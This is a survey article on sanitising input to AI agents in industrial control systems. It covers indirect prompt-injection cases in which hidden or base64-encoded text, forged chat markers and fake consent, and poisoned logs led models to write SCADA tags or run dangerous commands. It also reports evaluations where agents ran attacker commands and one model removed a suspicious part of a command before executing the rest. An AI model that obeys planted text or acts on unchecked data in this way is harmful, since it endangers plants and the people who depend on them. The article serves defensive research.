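# Prompt sanitisation for AI agents in industrial control and operational technology

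## Industrial control systems, AI agents and prompt sanitisation

Prompt sanitisation is a defence for AI agents, programs in which a language model reads material, chooses a step and calls other software to carry it out. A sanitiser removes or neutralises text that looks like an attack before the model reads the material. Researchers have worked on sanitisation mainly for assistants that read web pages, office documents and program code. Industrial plants are a newer setting, where an agent may read alarms, manuals and repair notes. In some installations the agent can also send commands to the machinery, so an attacker who plants a sentence in a document could start a motor or open a valve.

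The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do. Industrial control systems are the part of OT that runs factories and utilities. Security practices designed for offices suit them poorly. LMU (2026) lecture notes on the NIST guide rank availability above confidentiality because the plant has to keep running. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) notes that installing an update often means halting a production line, so operators delay updates or skip them. Much of the equipment is also old. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) networks date from an era of isolated plants and had no encryption or intrusion detection. In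 a Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders, 42% named legacy equipment that they cannot patch as their biggest cybersecurity risk, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026).

### How a plant is controlled

At a hypothetical pumping station, a pump lifts drinking water from a ground tank to a hilltop reservoir that supplies a town. The reservoir is five metres deep, and the utility wants four metres of water in it. A sensor measures the level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer in a cabinet beside the pump, reads the sensor, compares the reading with the four-metre setpoint, and switches the pump on or off. It repeats this loop many times a second without needing a person or a language model.

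A utility may have dozens of such cabinets. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software gathers their values in a control room. Engineers call each named value a tag. The reservoir level, the setpoint and the pump's on/off state are all tags. Operators watch the tags on screens, acknowledge alarms and change the values they have permission to change. A database called a historian stores past values. Engineers write the PLC's program on a separate computer, the engineering workstation, and load it into the cabinet from there. Anyone who takes over that workstation can rewrite the control logic itself, which is much worse than changing one value.

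Many plants add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors and controllers for emergency shutdown. The pumping station has a simple version, a float switch near the rim of the reservoir that cuts power to the pump whatever the PLC has ordered. Even if an operator, a PLC or an agent were completely deceived, the switch would still stop the water. Safety systems have also been attacked, though. Chigullapally and colleagues describe two earlier attacks on industrial control. The Stuxnet worm manipulated the PLCs of uranium centrifuges and destroyed machines while evading detection, and the Triton malware targeted the safety systems themselves.

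Engineers usually draw these systems as a stack of network levels, based on a reference model that Theodore J. Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed in the 1990s. The table follows the version in joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, and partner agencies in five other countries. The middle column shows where the invented station fits in the model.

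| Purdue level | At the pumping station | AI uses that the guidance lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump motor | A source of data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA software, operator screens | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
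| 4 and 5: business networks | Maintenance records, vendor manuals, office computers | Language models and agents, potentially on data exported from the plant |

The levels allow traffic between them to be limited to a few guarded crossings. Restricting connections this way protects well against an AI component that calls out to an unknown server, but less well against planted text. Some engineers think it largely settles the matter of AI. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues that a plant that follows the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards should run little risk from AI embedded in its control software, because the standards allow only explicitly approved connections. But a vendor's manual or an alarm record containing planted text reaches the agent over a connection the plant approved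 for that purpose, and rules about which machines may communicate don't restrict what the text says.

### How an agent reads and writes tags

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by four abilities: it can take input from its environment, keep state between turns, form and carry out plans, and change its environment through tools. A tool here is a function in ordinary software that the model can request by name.

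An operator at the pumping station might ask the agent to check last night's alarms. The agent program combines its standing instructions, the operator's request and a list of the available tools into one long text and sends it to the model. The model produces a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a request to read the reservoir level. The program, not the model, runs the request against the SCADA software and appends the result to the long text. It then sends the whole text back to the model, which produces the next request. The loop ends when the model writes an answer for the operator.

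This mechanism does not distinguish between reading a tag and writing a setpoint, which are entries of the same form in the agent's list of tools. An agent has write access because someone added the write tool to that list and gave it working credentials.

There is often another layer between the model and the machinery. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Stuttgart, Xia (2026) uses a digital twin, a software counterpart that stays synchronised with the physical equipment. The twin's representation gives the agent sensor readings, system states and a description of how the plant fits together, while its services are functions that turn the model's output into operations. Xia reports that his prototypes produced correct commands at a high rate, but he lists the need for human intervention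 in safety-critical conditions among the design's limits. CISA and ASD's ACSC go further and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 for presenting tools to a language model, has made such connections much easier to build. A programmer writes one MCP server in front of the SCADA software. The server publishes each tool's name, a plain-language description and the parameters the tool expects, and any agent that supports MCP can then use the tools without custom code. The model reads these descriptions, so a plant that adds a third party's server gives its agent new text to read as well as new functions. Chu describes a malicious MCP server that looks legitimate to the agent and extracts sensitive data through instructions hidden in its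 tool descriptions.

### How many plants have given an agent write access

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed industrial organisations in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 37% of organisations have deployed or are piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the operational deployments, 26% have write access to the control system, usually through the cloud. Another 26% of respondents were unsure about their own set-up.

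The "unsure" answers may be the most telling part. If they come from the same group as the others, the true share of deployments with write access lies anywhere between 26% and 52%. The SANS report has an explanation for the doubt: an installation typically combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and none of the three documents whether the whole can send commands. Another survey fits with this. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. (Two security vendors, Nozomi and BlastWave, sponsored that survey alongside the trade publication Industrial Cyber.)

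The SANS percentages are harder to assess. Neither Help Net Security's article nor the webcast announcement, SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), gives the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. The announcement names the security vendor OPSWAT as a sponsor and lists its director of product marketing as a presenter alongside the report's author, Michael Hoffman. The 26% is a share of deployments, so if its base is the full 37%, about one organisation in ten has confirmed write access, or fewer if "operational" excludes pilots. "AI" in the question also covers much more than language models. An optimiser that adjusts a furnace temperature every minute from sensor data would count, but it does not read text, so nobody can plant a sentence in its input. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC describes the same division, with predictive models at levels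 0 to 3 and language models mostly above them. The confirmed 26% therefore probably includes systems that are not language-model agents, and the published SANS percentages do not separate the two.

Other surveys also suggest that adoption is at an early stage. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 19% of respondents used AI of any sort across four or more operational areas. Nozomi Networks puts the use of agents for OT cybersecurity, a different job from process control, at 5.0% in production and 16.2% in a pilot or proof of concept. Planted text is therefore a concern for a minority of sites today, and at a fair number of sites nobody could say for certain whether it concerns them.

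### Why a model can mistake data for an order

Prompt injection means planting instructions in a model's input. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types them into the request. At a plant, that person would already be at an operator's terminal or using a stolen session, and could often operate the equipment without the agent's help. Indirect prompt injection doesn't require that access, because the attacker places the text in something the agent will read later, such as a document, a log or a web page.

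The underlying weakness is in how input reaches the model. Xia's description of an industrial agent illustrates this, though he wrote it for another purpose. His design treats the prompt template, which defines the agent's behaviour, as instruction, and the task objective and plant context as data. A pre-processing step then combines them into a single input text, which removes the distinction before the model receives it. Whether the model treats a given sentence as an instruction or as data then depends on its training.

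SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has a firmer solution. An attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form, and a poorly written program runs it as a command. Programmers prevent this by removing or encoding the dangerous characters, or by passing the typed value to the database separately from the command so that it can never run. Both methods work because a database language has a strict grammar that defines what a command is. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a major challenge for sanitising a language model's input, which is that instructions and data are not clearly separated, so a defence has to judge what a passage means.

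They tested undefended models by inserting an instruction at a random place in long texts, 100 from each collection, and counting how often the model followed it instead of doing its task. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, followed the planted instruction in 92% of cases when the text was a research paper. GPT-5, which newer models have since succeeded, did so in 13%. The kind of text mattered at least as much as the model. GPT-4.1 followed the instruction in 6% of cases in a collection of questions that draw on several documents, and in 73% when the text was program code. None of the collections contained alarm logs or SCADA records, and the models had no tools to call, so a successful attack could only produce a wrong answer. The variation in these rates is still relevant to a plant, because a low rate on ordinary prose is poor evidence of how a model will behave on unusual text such as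 plant telemetry (the logs, measurements and event records that a system produces about itself).

### What a sanitiser does

Suppose a model *g* receives a task *T* and a text *C*, joined end to end, and produces the answer *g*(*T* + *C*). If an attacker has altered *C*, the answer may be the attacker's. A sanitiser is a function *s* that comes before the model. It takes the task and the untrusted text and returns a cleaned text:

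*C′* = *s*(*T*, *C*)

The model then works from *g*(*T* + *C′*) and never receives the original. When *C* contains no attack, *C′* should be identical to *C*, or close enough that the task does not suffer. Some sanitisers, including PISanitizer, examine the text without using *T*. In an agent, the function has to run on every tool result, because each one is new untrusted text.

Geng and colleagues set three goals for such a function. Effectiveness means that *C′* no longer contains the planted text. Efficiency means that cleaning takes little computation compared with the model's own work. In a plant, this matters most during an upset, when hundreds of alarms may arrive within minutes and an operator is waiting. Utility means that *C′* still serves the task.

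Of the three, utility is where industrial text differs most from the text that researchers usually test. Geng and colleagues assume that the text a task operates on is data and generally contains no instructions. That is nearly true of a news article, but a pump manual consists largely of instructions, such as to close the discharge valve, start the motor and open the valve slowly. These are written for a technician, and the agent opened the manual to read them. A sanitiser that removes everything that reads like an order would remove these procedures, while one that keeps all technical text would let a forged procedure through.

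Several other defences go under similar names or do neighbouring jobs, and the differences have practical consequences in a plant.

An injection detector classifies the whole input without changing the text. If it detects an attack, the system blocks the input, which is often acceptable for an email assistant. For an agent at the pumping station, however, one suspicious line can block the night's entire alarm log, and an attacker could plant such a line to keep the agent from seeing the alarms. Some systems combine detection and sanitisation by running a detector first and then locating and removing the offending passage, but they still miss any attack the detector misses.

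A developer can also train the model to resist prompt injection, which leaves the input text unchanged. One approach marks the instruction and the data with special delimiters and trains the model to ignore any instructions in the data. Another trains it to rank the system's instructions above the user's, and the user's above those from third parties. A utility that rents a closed model over the internet cannot do this training itself and must rely on what the supplier offers. Geng and colleagues found that Meta-SecAlign, the strongest such method they tested, still failed when an attacker used the model's internals to optimise the wording of the attack.

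Checks on commands happen after the model has decided what to do. At the pumping station, a few lines of code could refuse any reservoir setpoint above five metres, since the reservoir is no deeper than that. The check works regardless of why the agent asked for six, and the SANS report recommends checks of this kind. Geng and colleagues object that, for policy-based defences in general, the right policy is hard to write down and many tasks, such as summarising a document, involve no action to check. The objection is weaker for a setpoint, because the equipment's specifications usually give its limits, but it applies fully to an agent that only advises a human.

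In privacy work, "prompt sanitisation" also means removing names, account numbers or trade secrets from a prompt before it goes to an outside provider. Plants have reason to want this too. Food Engineering describes well-meaning employees who paste control-system questions into public chatbots, and raises the question of what happens to the data afterwards. Privacy filters protect the plant's text from the model's operator. The sanitisers discussed here protect the agent from the text it reads, and neither kind of filter serves the other purpose.

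### Four classes of attack at one pumping station

The invented station illustrates the threats a sanitiser must deal with. Its agent reviews the night's records each morning and can read tags, search documents and write the reservoir setpoint. An attacker wants the setpoint changed to six metres. The reservoir can never reach that level, so the PLC would never stop the pump, and the reservoir would overflow unless the float switch cut in. The attacker could plant malicious input in four places: a vendor's PDF manual, the alarm log, a maintenance note and the level readings.

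The attacker hides an instruction in the manual where the model will read it but a person will not see it. It may be in white text on a white page, or in characters that a screen does not display. The program that extracts text from the PDF ignores colour and passes everything on, while an engineer who checks the file sees an ordinary manual. This case is fairly easy for a sanitiser, because it can compare what the page shows with what the model would receive, and few legitimate documents have reason to include invisible instructions. However, a sanitiser should not simply strip all invisible text. Scanned manuals, which are common for old equipment, often carry an invisible layer of machine-recognised text over the page image, and removing it would leave the agent with nothing to read.

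The alarm log contains a visible instruction addressed to the model. An attacker can put it there without access to the log, because many systems record the user name typed in a failed login, and anyone who can reach the login page can type a sentence in that field. A person reading the log would immediately see that the entry was odd, but the agent is there so that people don't have to read the log. The sanitiser can detect the instruction because it is out of place in a user name field, which should not contain a request to change a setpoint.

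The attacker disguises the order in the maintenance note as an ordinary diagnosis and remedy. The note says that the reservoir's level sensor has read two metres too high since its replacement, and that the setpoint should go up by two metres until someone recalibrates it. It does not mention an AI, override earlier instructions or hide anything. Technicians write notes like this all the time, and if the sensor did read two metres high, following the note would be right. The wording therefore contains very little evidence of an attack. To remove this note and keep the honest ones, a sanitiser would have to know something about the sensor or about who wrote the note.

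The attacker can plant false level readings that contain no instructions. A false value at the sensor also affects the PLC, a danger older than AI agents, but a false value can also exist only in the historian. Suppose the historian shows two metres all night while the reservoir held four. The PLC reads the sensor directly, so it worked correctly. The agent sees a reservoir two metres short of its target, reasonably concludes that the setpoint needs raising, and sets it to six metres.

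The pairing of places and classes is only illustrative. A manual can contain a false pressure limit, and a tag's description field can hold an open instruction as easily as a log can. An attacker can also combine classes, since a false reading in the historian would make the forged maintenance note much more convincing. But the four classes place very different demands on a defence that works by removing text. "2.0 metres" is a well-formed reading, so such a defence has nothing to remove. Finding out that it is false requires comparing it with another measurement, such as one from a second gauge or a flow meter that shows how much water the pump delivered overnight.

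## Hidden text that started a simulated pump

In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (July 2025), veganmosfet, a pseudonymous blogger on industrial security, described how text hidden in a PDF switched on a pump in a simulated plant. The blogger downloaded an open-source MCP server for WinCC, Siemens's SCADA software, and built a mock-up of WinCC for it to connect to. The server's documentation, Vogler's *WinCC V8 MCP Server* (2025), lists functions for logging in, reading tags, and writing values to one tag or to many at once.

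In the scenario, an engineer uses the same assistant for SCADA work and email. The engineer receives an email with a PDF attached and asks for a summary. The PDF looks like a request for a salary review, but it also contains small white text on the white page. The last hidden sentence is in base64, an encoding that writes any data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. It decodes to an instruction to set a pump's tag to true. The assistant, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 running in its desktop program, summarised the salary request normally and then called the write tool.

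The desktop program can ask the user to approve a tool call, and that question could have stopped the attack. But the engineer in the scenario had grown tired of the questions and had earlier clicked "always accept" for tag requests, so the pump came on without anyone approving it. (The post goes on to tell of damaged machines and a disrupted factory. That part is a story. Only a value in the mock-up changed.)

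The white text hid the order only from the engineer, while the encoding hides it from any program that searches for suspicious words. The encoding may also have made the model more likely to follow the order. veganmosfet (2025), in *Prompt Injection 101 with n8n*, suggests that a model decodes such a string in its own reasoning and then gives that reasoning more weight than a tool's reply. This is an interpretation, and the July post reports no run without the encoding for comparison.

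### Six models and a web page

A single success could be a quirk of one model. In November 2025 the same author, veganmosfet, tested six models in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*. The agent this time was a simple Python program that could fetch a web page, read a local file and use one MCP server. The server gave it access to a mock SCADA system with a few tags, including a pump's on/off state, its flow and a tank level. The user asked about a web page that contained a block of transparent text.

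The model's input included two warnings. Its standing instructions said to prefer read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else, and the description of the write tool said the operation controlled real industrial equipment. The agent program had no approval step, so any write the model requested went through.

| Model | Size in parameters (learned numbers) | Hidden text that started the pump |
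|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | A false error message with the write as its repair, and a forged exchange in which the user agrees |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 billion | The same text |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | The same text |
| MiniMax-M2 | 230 billion | The same text |
| GPT-4o | Closed model | A supposed game in which writes are harmless, with a forged end to the tool's reply and a forged consent |
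| GPT-5 | Closed model | A puzzle, an encoded claim that the equipment is not real, and another word in place of "set" |

The same text worked on all four open models, although the largest has more than fifty times as many parameters as the smallest. GPT-5 took more effort. veganmosfet notes that GPT-5 refuses write operations without explicit permission but accepted the substitute word more readily. When asked afterwards why it had not checked first, GPT-5 replied with an apology and said it should never act on riddles or on outside claims that a system is only a demo. It gave this correct rule just after breaking it, so plant operators can't learn much about an agent's safety by asking the agent.

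The post on n8n, a low-code tool for automating workflows, describes attacks using the same mock SCADA system. In one that failed, the page contained a hidden but undisguised order, and the open model GLM-4.6 reported the order to the user for approval. More elaborate pages then worked, one on most open models and GPT-4o, and another on GPT-5.

These results show that the attacks are possible but give very little evidence of how often they would work. One person wrote the attack texts and published the ones that succeeded, without counting attempts. The November post says that reliable attacks on GPT-5 would take more time, which suggests the published one was not reliable. The simulated plant was also easier to harm than a real one, because the mock server stored any value it received, whereas a PLC might have refused to start a pump in the wrong phase of operation.

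Newer models have since replaced these and may be more resistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition tested agents in general, so the rates may not hold for a plant. Even at 0.5%, an attacker would succeed about once in 200 tries, and could make 200 tries in an afternoon through a login page that logs every failed user name.

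### A rule-based cleaner on such a document

The author's remedy is to remove the write tools and disable writes in the SCADA system. None of the set-ups had a sanitiser. The simplest kind is a rule-based cleaner, which applies fixed rules and uses no language model. Nobody appears to have run one on these documents, but the attack texts are public, so we can work out what each rule would have done.

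A sanitiser might start by keeping only the text a person would see. In a PDF, it checks the colour, size and position of the text, and drops whatever blends into the page, is too small to read or lies outside the visible area. In a web page, it checks the styling. This rule alone would have stopped every attack in the three posts, because each hid its instructions in white or transparent text. Ordinary conversion to plain text doesn't remove hidden text. The hidden instructions still reached the model even though veganmosfet had switched on n8n's option to convert fetched pages to plain text.

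The rule needs an exception for scanned manuals with an invisible text layer. Engineering drawings are harder, since a piping diagram can have pale grey notes, tiny valve numbers and layers that the reader switches on and off, and a strict threshold would delete some of them. The cleaner could instead turn each page into an image and read it back with text recognition, so that the model receives only what is visible. But text recognition makes mistakes, such as missing a decimal point and reading 2.5 bar as 25 bar.

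Normalising characters means replacing unusual forms of a character with a standard one and deleting invisible characters. It would have removed nothing here, because the hidden orders used ordinary characters, but it helps the other rules, since an invisible character inside a word hides the word from a pattern search. The choice of standard form matters more in a plant than in an office because it can change a value. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, defines a thorough form called NFKC that turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so 10³ becomes 103. The milder NFC form keeps the superscript but leaves more disguised characters in place. Neither form converts a Cyrillic letter into the Latin letter it resembles.

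The cleaner can also find long runs of base64 characters, decode them and check whether the result is readable. In the July PDF this would have exposed the order to switch on the pump. On the GPT-5 page it would have exposed the claim that the equipment was not real, but the puzzle would have stayed. This rule would have missed the text that worked on the four open models, because that text was not encoded. Engineering files also contain many legitimate strings that look encoded, such as firmware checksums, licence keys and security certificates. A technician who asks the agent whether a firmware file matches the vendor's checksum needs that checksum intact. Decoding helps to distinguish a checksum from a hidden order, because the checksum usually decodes to gibberish and the order to a readable sentence. Flagging a doubtful string is safer than deleting it, provided somebody has time to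 review the flags.

Another rule neutralises markers that imitate chat roles or tool replies. An agent program inserts markers into the model's input to show where each part begins and ends. veganmosfet printed the raw input to a locally run Qwen3 model, which showed the tool's reply inside a turn labelled as the user's. A web page with imitation markers can therefore appear to end the tool's reply and add a line in which the user consents. The page for the open models contained such a forged exchange, and the GPT-4o page also had a forged closing marker. A cleaner can replace the exact markers with harmless characters and strip role labels from the start of lines. It must do this after converting the page to text, because the GPT-4o page stored the marker's brackets as HTML codes that conversion can turn back into brackets. This would remove the forged consent but leave the false error message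 and its proposed repair. It is unknown whether the open models would still have obeyed.

Few pump manuals contain a chat program's exact markers, so removing them does almost no harm. Removing role labels is riskier because an operating log may legitimately begin lines with "User" or "System". Models may also treat other punctuation as a boundary. A sanitiser that tries to cover that too must strip a broad range of characters, which damages web addresses and file paths. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that this lowered attack success but greatly reduced utility. Stripping characters would also damage tag names. The pump tags in the 2025 demonstrations contain colons, and an agent that receives a tag without them may not find the pump.

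Limits on type and length would have helped least here. A letter is free text, so there is no type to enforce, and the hidden sentences were short enough to fit within any sensible limit. These limits are more useful on the SCADA server's replies. The mock server declares each tag's value as either a number or true/false, so a cleaner that accepts nothing else there would keep sentences out of that field. On documents, a length limit can do harm. If the cleaner cuts a long shutdown procedure after ten pages, the agent never receives the remaining steps.

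Suppose the attacker writes the order in visible black text instead. The PDF is a start-up procedure, and one line is an instruction to switch on the transfer pump before opening the outlet valve. The line uses ordinary characters and contains no encoded string or forged marker, so it passes every rule. None of the rules compares it with the user's task or the state of the plant. The attacker risks discovery, because an engineer who opens the file can read the order, and one who knows the pump may object. The order would look absurd in a salary request, but it might go unnoticed for years on page 140 of a manual.

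### Later tests on simulated plants

As of November 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a sanitiser on a language-model agent connected to a plant, real or simulated. The closest work, *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), compared ways of stopping dangerous commands on a small simulated power grid. One was a text filter that blocked commands associated with any of four visible attack markers. In 500 trials under attack, 421 proposed commands were unsafe, and the filter let 210 of those through. It caught explicit overrides and role-play but missed obfuscated orders and poisoned procedures that the agent had retrieved.

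The figure of 210 is weak evidence. The experiment replaced the language model with a random generator set to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time. The filter's markers matched two of the four attack styles, so a result near one half was largely predetermined. The filter also blocked commands outright, which makes it closer to an injection detector than to a sanitiser.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used real models. Five agents played the crew of a simulated nuclear control room while an attacker sent them messages, posing, for instance, as a regulator, a manager or a vendor. The researchers replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. The plant lost a critical safety function, such as removing heat from the core, in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions, depending on the model. A third of the sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four.

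The benchmark has ten optional guardrails, including a signature check on incoming messages and a two-person rule, but none that cleans the text. In a separate run with newly generated attacks, switching on all ten lowered GPT-5.4-mini's loss rate from 27.1% to 20.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose slightly, from 36.4% to 38.5%. Lee and colleagues ran each model with a single random seed, so the rise may be noise. Still, a plant that changes models would be unwise to assume that a sanitiser tested with the old one works equally well with the new one.

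*SiLR* (2026) placed a check on the actions of an agent running a simulated grid. None of 60 attack episodes succeeded, including those with an injected message posing as an operator's override, though with so few episodes the true success rate could be as high as 6%. The check acted on the agent's commands, so the result does not show whether sanitising its input would work. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, a testbed for agents in power systems and other OT. It may be better suited to testing a sanitiser because users can vary one component at a time, such as the prompts or the tools, and measure the effect. The announcement gives no results and does not mention prompt injection.

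The most recent test, from November 2026, used a visible note. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Qianxue Xia (2026; not the Xia who wrote the Stuttgart dissertation) had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 decide on requests to feed more solar power into a simulated distribution grid. False telemetry made 29 unsafe requests look safe, but the agents could check it against independent meters. Without the note, none of their decisions on those requests pushed the grid past its voltage limit. When a note from the company that manages the solar units said that verification was not required, Haiku approved two of the unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar units and none where the grid model predicted the largest voltage rise. Opus approved none. Each model handled each case once, so the differences between them could be due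 to chance. As Qianxue Xia describes it, the note was a plain statement from a business partner, and a rule-based cleaner would have passed it on unchanged.

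## Poisoned logs against keyword filters and injection detectors

Software commonly stores the input that caused an error, so an attacker's sentence can end up in an error log, just as it can in a record of failed logins. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested agents that read such logs and could run commands to fix the problems they found. These agents worked in cloud computing, but their job resembles that of the agent at the pumping station.

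### Forty-two records and eight models

Shah wrote 42 log entries and similar records, surrounded them with realistic text and stored them on Amazon's cloud service. Ten were harmless, and the other 32 contained a command that an attacker would want the agent to run, such as one that widens an account's permissions or downloads a program. Some attacks were open instructions with an obvious marker. Others were disguised as advice, with an ordinary error message followed by a remedy that cited an invented procedure number. In the rest, Shah split the command across lines or embedded it in structured data.

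Eight models read each record five times under each of three prompts. The active prompt told the agent to investigate and fix problems. The passive prompt added an instruction to report findings without executing any fixes, and the encouraged prompt told the agent to execute fixes directly. The test program intercepted every command, so none ran.

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word, active prompt | The same, passive prompt | Ran any dangerous command, active prompt | Ran a dangerous command on a harmless record, active prompt |
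|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

With a one-sentence instruction not to execute fixes, seven of the eight models ran the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials. A plant that only wants advice loses nothing by adding it. Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials, which an agent without a write tool could not have done. Encouraging the agent to execute fixes had no consistent effect. On the six attacks that would have run the attacker's own code, GPT-4o's count rose from 22 to 28 of 30 trials, while Llama's fell from 29 to 19.

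The word-for-word count makes Sonnet 4.6 look safer than it was. It never ran a planted command, but it ran a dangerous command it had composed itself in 31 of 160 attack trials and in none of the 50 trials on harmless records. The planted text probably influenced it, even though it identified an injection in 115 of the 160 attack trials. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on poisoned ones, so some of its 15.6% may have little to do with the attacks.

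Llama's 44% on harmless records should worry plant operators more than software companies. Some of those records were reports of resolved incidents, which listed steps already completed. Shift logs consist largely of such entries. If an operator wrote on Tuesday that she had raised a setpoint by ten centimetres, an agent that reads the entry as an order on Wednesday will raise it again. No attacker is involved, so a sanitiser has nothing to remove.

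Sonnet's 0% applies only to the 32 texts that Shah wrote. In August 2026 the security company Tenet demonstrated a log attack that worked 90% of the time on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the same model, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) gives the rate as nine out of ten, so the number of attempts may have been small. Tenet sent a web request that a firewall was bound to block. As intended, the firewall blocked the request and logged it, including a field where Tenet had written text that looked like a security scanner's findings. An agent reviewing the log then acted to fix the problem the text described.

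### What the injection detectors caught

Shah also passed every tool result through commercial and open-source injection detectors, which logged their results without blocking anything. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged only the most obvious of the 32 attacks. Google's Model Armor flagged none. A classifier from the company ProtectAI flagged one attack and one harmless record. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail did not inspect tool results, which a buyer might not realise.

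The detectors did flag the same attack texts when Shah presented them without the log format. He attributes the difference to the surrounding timestamps, severity levels and service names, which make the text look like routine operational material. This suggests that detection could be easily improved by extracting the free-text fields from the log and giving them to the detector separately. Shah did not test this defence, and it could cause false alarms, because an honest technician's remedy also looks more like an order when it stands alone.

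Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, report a far better result using a 14-billion-parameter language model as the detector. Its prompt distinguished logs describing an attack from logs containing orders. The model caught 94.5% of 200 attacks and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. Adding a simple pattern filter in front of it raised the catch rate to 95.0% with no further false alarms.

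The two results conflict less than they seem to. Koutidis and colleagues took their attacks from public collections of harmful requests, which are used to test whether a chatbot will refuse, and wrapped them in log formats. Shah's disguised remedies fit in a server log, where a plainly harmful request is out of place. The pattern filter's test was even easier, because its designers built it to reverse the four disguises they had applied themselves, including lookalike letters and invisible characters.

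Koutidis and colleagues intend their system for industrial use, and it can collect logs from PLCs and SCADA software, but they acknowledge that they tested it on logs from ordinary servers. It was also slow, taking about 14 seconds to process a harmless line on a single Apple computer, including the main model's answer. At that rate, 300 alarms sent one at a time would take 70 minutes. Faster hardware and batching would help, but the system would need to be far faster for an operator to use it during a process upset.

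### The command that lost its suspicious part

*LogJack* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address to which the command would have sent data, but then ran the rest, which changed a setting in the production system. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute" but does not say how often it happened.

Here the model did its own cleaning, but a separate sanitiser could produce the same outcome. Suppose the forged maintenance note at the pumping station contains both advice to raise the setpoint and an open instruction to send the tank data to an outside address. If a sanitiser removes the instruction, the agent receives a note with an ordinary remedy and loses the best evidence that the note was forged. An attacker could even include the instruction as a decoy for the sanitiser to find.

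Partial cleaning can therefore make an attack more likely to be accepted than leaving it whole would. When the sanitiser detects an order in a log entry, it should treat all the free text in that entry as suspect and withhold it. It should keep the time, the tag and the measured value, and tell the operator. A false detection loses some legitimate text, but less than blocking the whole log would.

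### What a keyword scrubber added

A keyword scrubber searches text for phrases typical of attacks and replaces them with a neutral marker. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested one on security logs. They generated 200 synthetic logs for each of three tasks, 120 of them recording a real intrusion attempt, and planted attack text in those 120. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 used here without tools, then classified each log, summarised it or recommended a response, depending on the task. An attack counted as successful if the model called the intrusion harmless, left it out of the summary or played it down, or recommended doing nothing.

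The naive mode passed the logs to the model unchanged. Structured prompting put each field between labelled tags and told the model that field values were untrusted data. The scrubbed mode added the keyword scrubber to structured prompting. The constrained mode used structured prompting without the scrubber and required the output to follow a fixed template. The table gives average attack success over four styles of attack.

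| Defence mode | Classification | Summary | Recommended response | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Structured | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Scrubbed | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Constrained | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

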